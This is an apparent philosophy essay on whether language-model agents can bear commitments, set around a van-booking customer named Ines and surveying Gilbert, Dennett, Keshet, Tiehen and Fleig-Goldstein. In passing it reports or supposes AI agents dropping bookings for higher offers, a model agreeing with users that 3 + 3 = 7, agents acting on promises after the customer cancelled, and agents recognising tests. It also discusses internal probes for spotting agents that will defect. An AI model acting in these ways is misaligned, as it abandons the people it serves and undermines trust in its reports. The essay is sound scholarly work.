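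Gilbert's joint commitments pose a deeper problem because they can hold even when nobody involved intends to carry them out. If Marta and José are jointly committed to walking to the bank but each secretly plans to stop halfway, anyone who predicts from the commitment that they will arrive will be wrong.

An interpretationist could reply that the agreement still predicts how they will stop. If José had agreed to nothing, he could turn round. Instead he plans to complain about his knee, which makes sense if he recognises that he owes Marta the rest of the walk. This is a good reply, but it only concerns whether José takes himself to be bound. On Gilbert's account, he would be bound even if he walked off without an excuse and never thought about it again. Interpretationism is a theory of attitudes, so it needs a separate account of obligations.

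### Representations and stable behaviour

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask for more than successful prediction. They look for internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act, because nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of the two.

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for representations strong. In one study they describe, researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the position on the board from the language model's internal activity. The probe's error rate was only 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that a model's outputs depend on such internal states.

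Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about language models' dispositions to act. Coding agents break a large job into parts, write a plan, follow it and revise it when tests fail. This looks much like acting on an intention. But users set their goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Small changes in wording can also change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious objection to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they conclude that the evidence is not decisive.

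They suggest two possible answers to the threat. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own goals, so the one playing chess on Tuesday need not share the interests of the one that wrote poetry on Monday. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different outputs.

Either answer might let us say that the agent has intentions, but neither does much to show that it has commitments. If each session is a new agent, the one that promised Ines a van on Monday no longer exists on Tuesday. Tuesday's agent can keep the promise only if it finds a record of it and treats the promise as its own. If the agent's one stable goal is to please whoever is writing to it, that goal is coherent, but the agent would still be a poor partner. It may please Ines on Monday by promising her the van, then please another customer on Tuesday by giving it to them.

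### The realist case

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives a realist argument that turns on commitment. Leaving out a premise about free will, it runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Such an agent must have states that are meaningful for the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Language models lack both.
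4. So language models are not morally responsible for what they do.

A thermometer illustrates the third step. Its reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. A person who intends to keep a promise but fails can recognise the failure and accept it as hers. Keshet thinks a language model is more like the thermometer. It calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is and picks one, often partly at random. The same prompt may therefore produce a promise on one occasion and a refusal on another, but Keshet denies that this variation amounts to a choice.

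Keshet replies to Dennett that treating a system as if it had beliefs helps us anticipate its behaviour, but does not show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. Interpretationists would deny that there is any such further fact, so the reply mostly restates the disagreement. Keshet also accepts that we can anticipate the agent's behaviour this way, which is what Ines needs for practical purposes.

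One of Keshet's examples does bear on reliability. A model may tell one user that people ought to keep their promises and then help another justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two. If Keshet is right about this, interpretationists should also hesitate to call the model committed to keeping promises, because that description would predict its behaviour badly.

Other philosophers argue that language models cannot make promises at all. Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that a speaker who promises or asserts something must intend the hearer to recognise what the speaker intends. This requires an understanding of minds, which requires an understanding of causes, since beliefs and desires cause people to act.

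Tiehen thinks that language models cannot acquire that understanding from statistical patterns alone. Church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836 show that a day was 71% more likely to be rainy if the church had held prayers for rain in the previous month. This is probably because droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain, but the correlation alone fits equally well with prayer causing rain. A system that learns only correlations, and starts with no assumptions about causes, cannot tell these explanations apart. Tiehen concludes that a chatbot could produce the words of a prayer at all the right moments and still not be praying. The same would apply to a chatbot saying "A van will come at six".

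Tiehen accepts that language models do well on tests of understanding other minds. On questions about what one person thinks another thinks, nested six levels deep, GPT-4 got 93% right and people got 82%. Tiehen thinks this is because the models have learned how words like "believe" and "want" are related, without learning what beliefs and wants do.

The premise about causes is the weakest part of this argument when applied to AI agents. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and changes the code is intervening in the world and observing the result, as people do to learn about causes. Tiehen also acknowledges that on some theories a speaker can perform speech acts without representing anyone's mental states.

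Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend an even stronger conclusion. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention settles whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. If a language model has no such intentions, nothing settles what its words mean. The agent's "six" would then mean neither six in the morning nor six in the evening. Ines gives the message what they call an "ersatz meaning" by reading it as if a competent speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn true things this way.

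Part of their case is that a model represents the word "bat" by the same list of numbers whatever it means. Goldstein and Levinstein's description of how these models work suggests that this is true only at the start. As the model processes a sentence, it repeatedly updates each word's numbers to reflect the words before it, so "bat" after "cricket" and "bat" after "vampire" can end up with quite different numbers. This doesn't prove that the model intends either meaning, but the information needed to tell the two meanings apart may be there.

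Few people defend the claim that only real commitment protects partners from defection. Keshet argues that language models cannot bear commitments, but is concerned with moral responsibility, not how often they let people down. Tiehen, like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, is concerned with what the models' words count as, and takes no position on whether the models have intentions of other kinds. Gilbert does argue that joint commitment makes partners more dependable, but the creatures she describes are human-like by design. None of these philosophers argues that commitment is the only protection, and experiments already count against that claim, because code that transferred chips automatically prevented some breaches whatever the agents intended.

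### Positions in between

Some researchers try to build or measure commitment before philosophers agree on what it is. *(How) Can robots make commitments? A pragmatic approach* (2014) considers how to design robots that make commitments, are motivated to honour them, and expect others to be motivated in the same way. A robot that met this description would have at least a functional commitment. A removal agent that kept every booking but didn't expect the customer to be there would fail the third requirement. It would be reliable, but it wouldn't treat the job as something it and the customer had undertaken together.

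Strasser and Wilby propose an AI-stance for machines that people work with. They think the intentional stance credits such machines with too much and the design stance with too little. In the AI-stance, we treat a machine as fully rational about means but as having no view about ends, which its designers or users supply. For example, a navigation system may be far better than a driver at finding a route, but the driver chooses the destination.

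This means Ines can trust the agent to find the quickest way to get a van across town, but she should ask what goal the company has given it. If the company changes the goal from "serve every booking" to "earn as much as possible", the agent will pursue the new goal just as skilfully, so on this view it is the company's commitment that protects her.

Strasser and Wilby based their 2023 proposal partly on the expectation that human-level general intelligence was not close. Agents now choose many intermediate goals for themselves, which blurs the line between means and ends. But Goldstein and Levinstein, who discuss these newer agents, agree that the overall goal still comes from the user's prompt.

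*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) proposes a way to test whether an agent is committed to a goal without reading its mind. The tester picks a goal, such as obeying traffic laws, and changes the agent's circumstances to make the goal harder or easier to achieve. The agent has a "meta-reflective capacity" for the goal if it keeps doing as well as its limits allow, changing its methods when it needs to. Fleig-Goldstein argues that an agent is committed to a goal if and only if it has this capacity.

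Commitments can then differ in strength. One vegan will eat meat if a restaurant has nothing else, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. Fleig-Goldstein compares two agents by listing the pressures that would make each one abandon its commitment. If the second agent's list includes everything on the first's and more, the first agent has the stronger commitment. For example, a removal agent that drops bookings only when someone offers double the price is more strongly committed than one that also drops them when a stranger falsely claims that the customer has cancelled. If one agent gives way only to money and the other only to false claims, the method does not rank them.

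The test can also distinguish a weak commitment from one with an exception. Two vegans might both eat meat on the island. One feels it is wrong, and the other believes veganism does not apply in emergencies. More willpower would change what the first vegan does, but not what the second does.

Fleig-Goldstein credits current language models with limited commitments of this kind. GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 = 7 if a user insisted, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4 may just have had more training on sums, and it lost nothing by giving the right answer. The failure of some image generators is more instructive. When asked for a room with no elephant, they drew an elephant, apologised when the user complained, and then drew another one, so Ines would learn to ignore apologies from a partner like that.

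The test's result depends heavily on which goal the tester chooses. In the office-chat experiments, Qwen3.5-9B often carried out promises after the person entitled to cancel them had done so. If the tester chose "send the van", an agent that sent it after Ines had cancelled would look more committed than one that did as she asked. The goal should be "send the van unless Ines releases you". The test then comes much closer to measuring a commitment to her, though it still does not show that the agent owes her anything.

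### Two agents with identical records

Two hypothetical removal agents, Alder and Birch, have each kept 200 bookings in a row and turned down offers of up to €50 more than the agreed price. Tomorrow a customer will offer €500 more for the van that Ines has booked. Alder would keep her booking, and Birch would drop it.

A careful interpretationist doesn't have to say that Alder and Birch are equally committed today, as they would be if only their records mattered. Lederman and Mahowald's criterion of power requires an attribution to give the right predictions for many circumstances, including ones that have not arisen. "Birch is committed to Ines's booking" predicts, among other things, that Birch would turn down €500. That prediction is false today, and it would be false even if nobody ever made the offer, just as a glass can be fragile without ever being dropped. A careful interpretationist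 can therefore agree with a realist that Birch was less committed all along and that Ines could not have known this from the record.

They would disagree about a third agent, Cedar, which would do exactly what Alder would in every possible situation, but by looking up answers in an enormous table. A realist may deny that Cedar is committed to anything. But Ines would do equally well with either agent, because the two are equally reliable by definition.

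The two views therefore disagree about reliability only if facts about an agent's internal workings can predict what its past behaviour cannot. Suppose Ines is about to hire an agent with the same spotless record and thinks it is equally likely to be like Alder or like Birch. Agents like Alder turn down a very large offer 95% of the time, and agents like Birch 10% of the time, so she should estimate a 52.5% chance that her booking survives such an offer. Now suppose an internal probe raises a warning for 80% of agents like Birch and 10% of agents like Alder. Her estimate rises to about 80% if there is no warning and falls to about 19% if there is one. A probe that raised warnings equally often for both kinds would leave her estimate at 52.5%.

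Nobody yet knows whether such a probe is possible. Fleig-Goldstein expects that reading beliefs and intentions inside AI systems will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, partly because of a critique by Levinstein and Herrmann. They found that probes meant to detect what a model believes failed on changes as simple as adding "not" to a sentence. Later researchers found that probes for truthfulness could work on one task and fail on others. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful, because researchers have complete access to a language model's internal workings, but nobody has such access to a human brain.

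Fleig-Goldstein's doubts apply most clearly to probes meant to identify a full belief or intention. A probe for defection could be much cruder, because it would only need to find some internal signal that tends to occur in agents that later abandon their partners, whatever that signal represents. But it would have to work for temptations that were missing from its training data, and the truthfulness probes failed to generalise beyond their training data.

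The company could also copy its agent and offer the copy €500, which nobody can do with Karl. This would expose Birch at once, without any theory of how it works internally. The test would work less well if the agent could recognise it, and it would miss any weakness the testers hadn't thought of. A probe would add most in those two cases.

If probes predicted defection better than behaviour does, interpretationists could welcome the result. They could treat the inner signal as evidence about what the agent would do, just as a doctor uses a blood test to predict symptoms. The result would count against anyone, interpretationist or not, who judges agents only by their records.

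### Prediction and the right to complain

A descriptive expectation that an agent will do something gives no one a right to complain if the agent fails to do it. Suppose the lights of the bakery opposite have woken Ines at five every morning for years. If the baker oversleeps one day, she has no complaint against him, because he promised her nothing.

People can also have a right to complain when they expected their partner to break a commitment. If Karl is well known for breaking his word, everyone may expect him to leave for the concert after saying "Yes, let's", but Ines can still rebuke him when he does. Successful prediction is therefore neither enough to give a partner this right nor necessary for it.

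Dennett has a separate "personal stance" for dealing with someone as an ethical being, as Strasser and Wilby note, so he does not base moral standing on the intentional stance either. An interpretationist can consistently say both that a removal agent intends to send a van and that Ines has no right to rebuke the agent.

Interpretationism could still be part of the basis for such a right. On Gilbert's account, Ines has standing to complain only if both parties expressed readiness for the commitment. The agent's "Yes, a van will come at six" might count as expressing readiness if it is correct to attribute intentions to the agent, but it cannot if Tiehen is right. In either case, any right to complain would come from the commitment having been made, not from the accuracy of Ines's predictions. Someone would also have to show that an agent can owe anything to anyone, and Keshet's argument carries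 more weight on that question than on reliability.

Ines may have a good complaint against the company even if she has none against its agent. Passengers can hold a railway to its printed timetable, even though a timetable has no intentions. This can be true even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is right, because a company can agree to be bound by what a reasonable customer would take its agent's messages to mean. Such an agreement would settle whether "six" meant the morning or the evening, and it would give the company a reason to make its agents write more clearly.

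### What would favour each view

Several possible findings would bear on the dispute. These would support judging an agent's commitments by its behaviour, as interpretationists do:

- Attributing commitments to agents predicts what they do under new temptations better than their instructions or payoffs do, even after testers reword the prompts.
- Agents that resist a wide range of staged temptations go on to resist real ones, and measurements of their internal states do not improve the forecast.

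These would support the realist idea that something inside the agent matters:

- Agents with matching records and matching test results later defect at different rates, and an internal difference that researchers measured beforehand shows which ones will.
- Researchers find an internal representation of what the agent owes Ines. When they weaken it, the agent starts to drop her bookings, although it is still as good at booking vans and still estimates its gains correctly.

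Other findings would count against attributing commitments to an agent at all, for example that it keeps its word only while its owner's instructions require it to, or that a trivial change of wording reverses its decision about the van.

Weakening a representation would be the most informative experiment, since it would test whether the agent keeps its word because of what it owes. Even a clear result would not settle whether that representation means anything to the agent itself, as Keshet requires. A developer could start with the easier comparison by taking many versions of an agent that had all passed the same tests, recording their internal activity as they accepted a booking, and then offering each more money for the van than any test had included.
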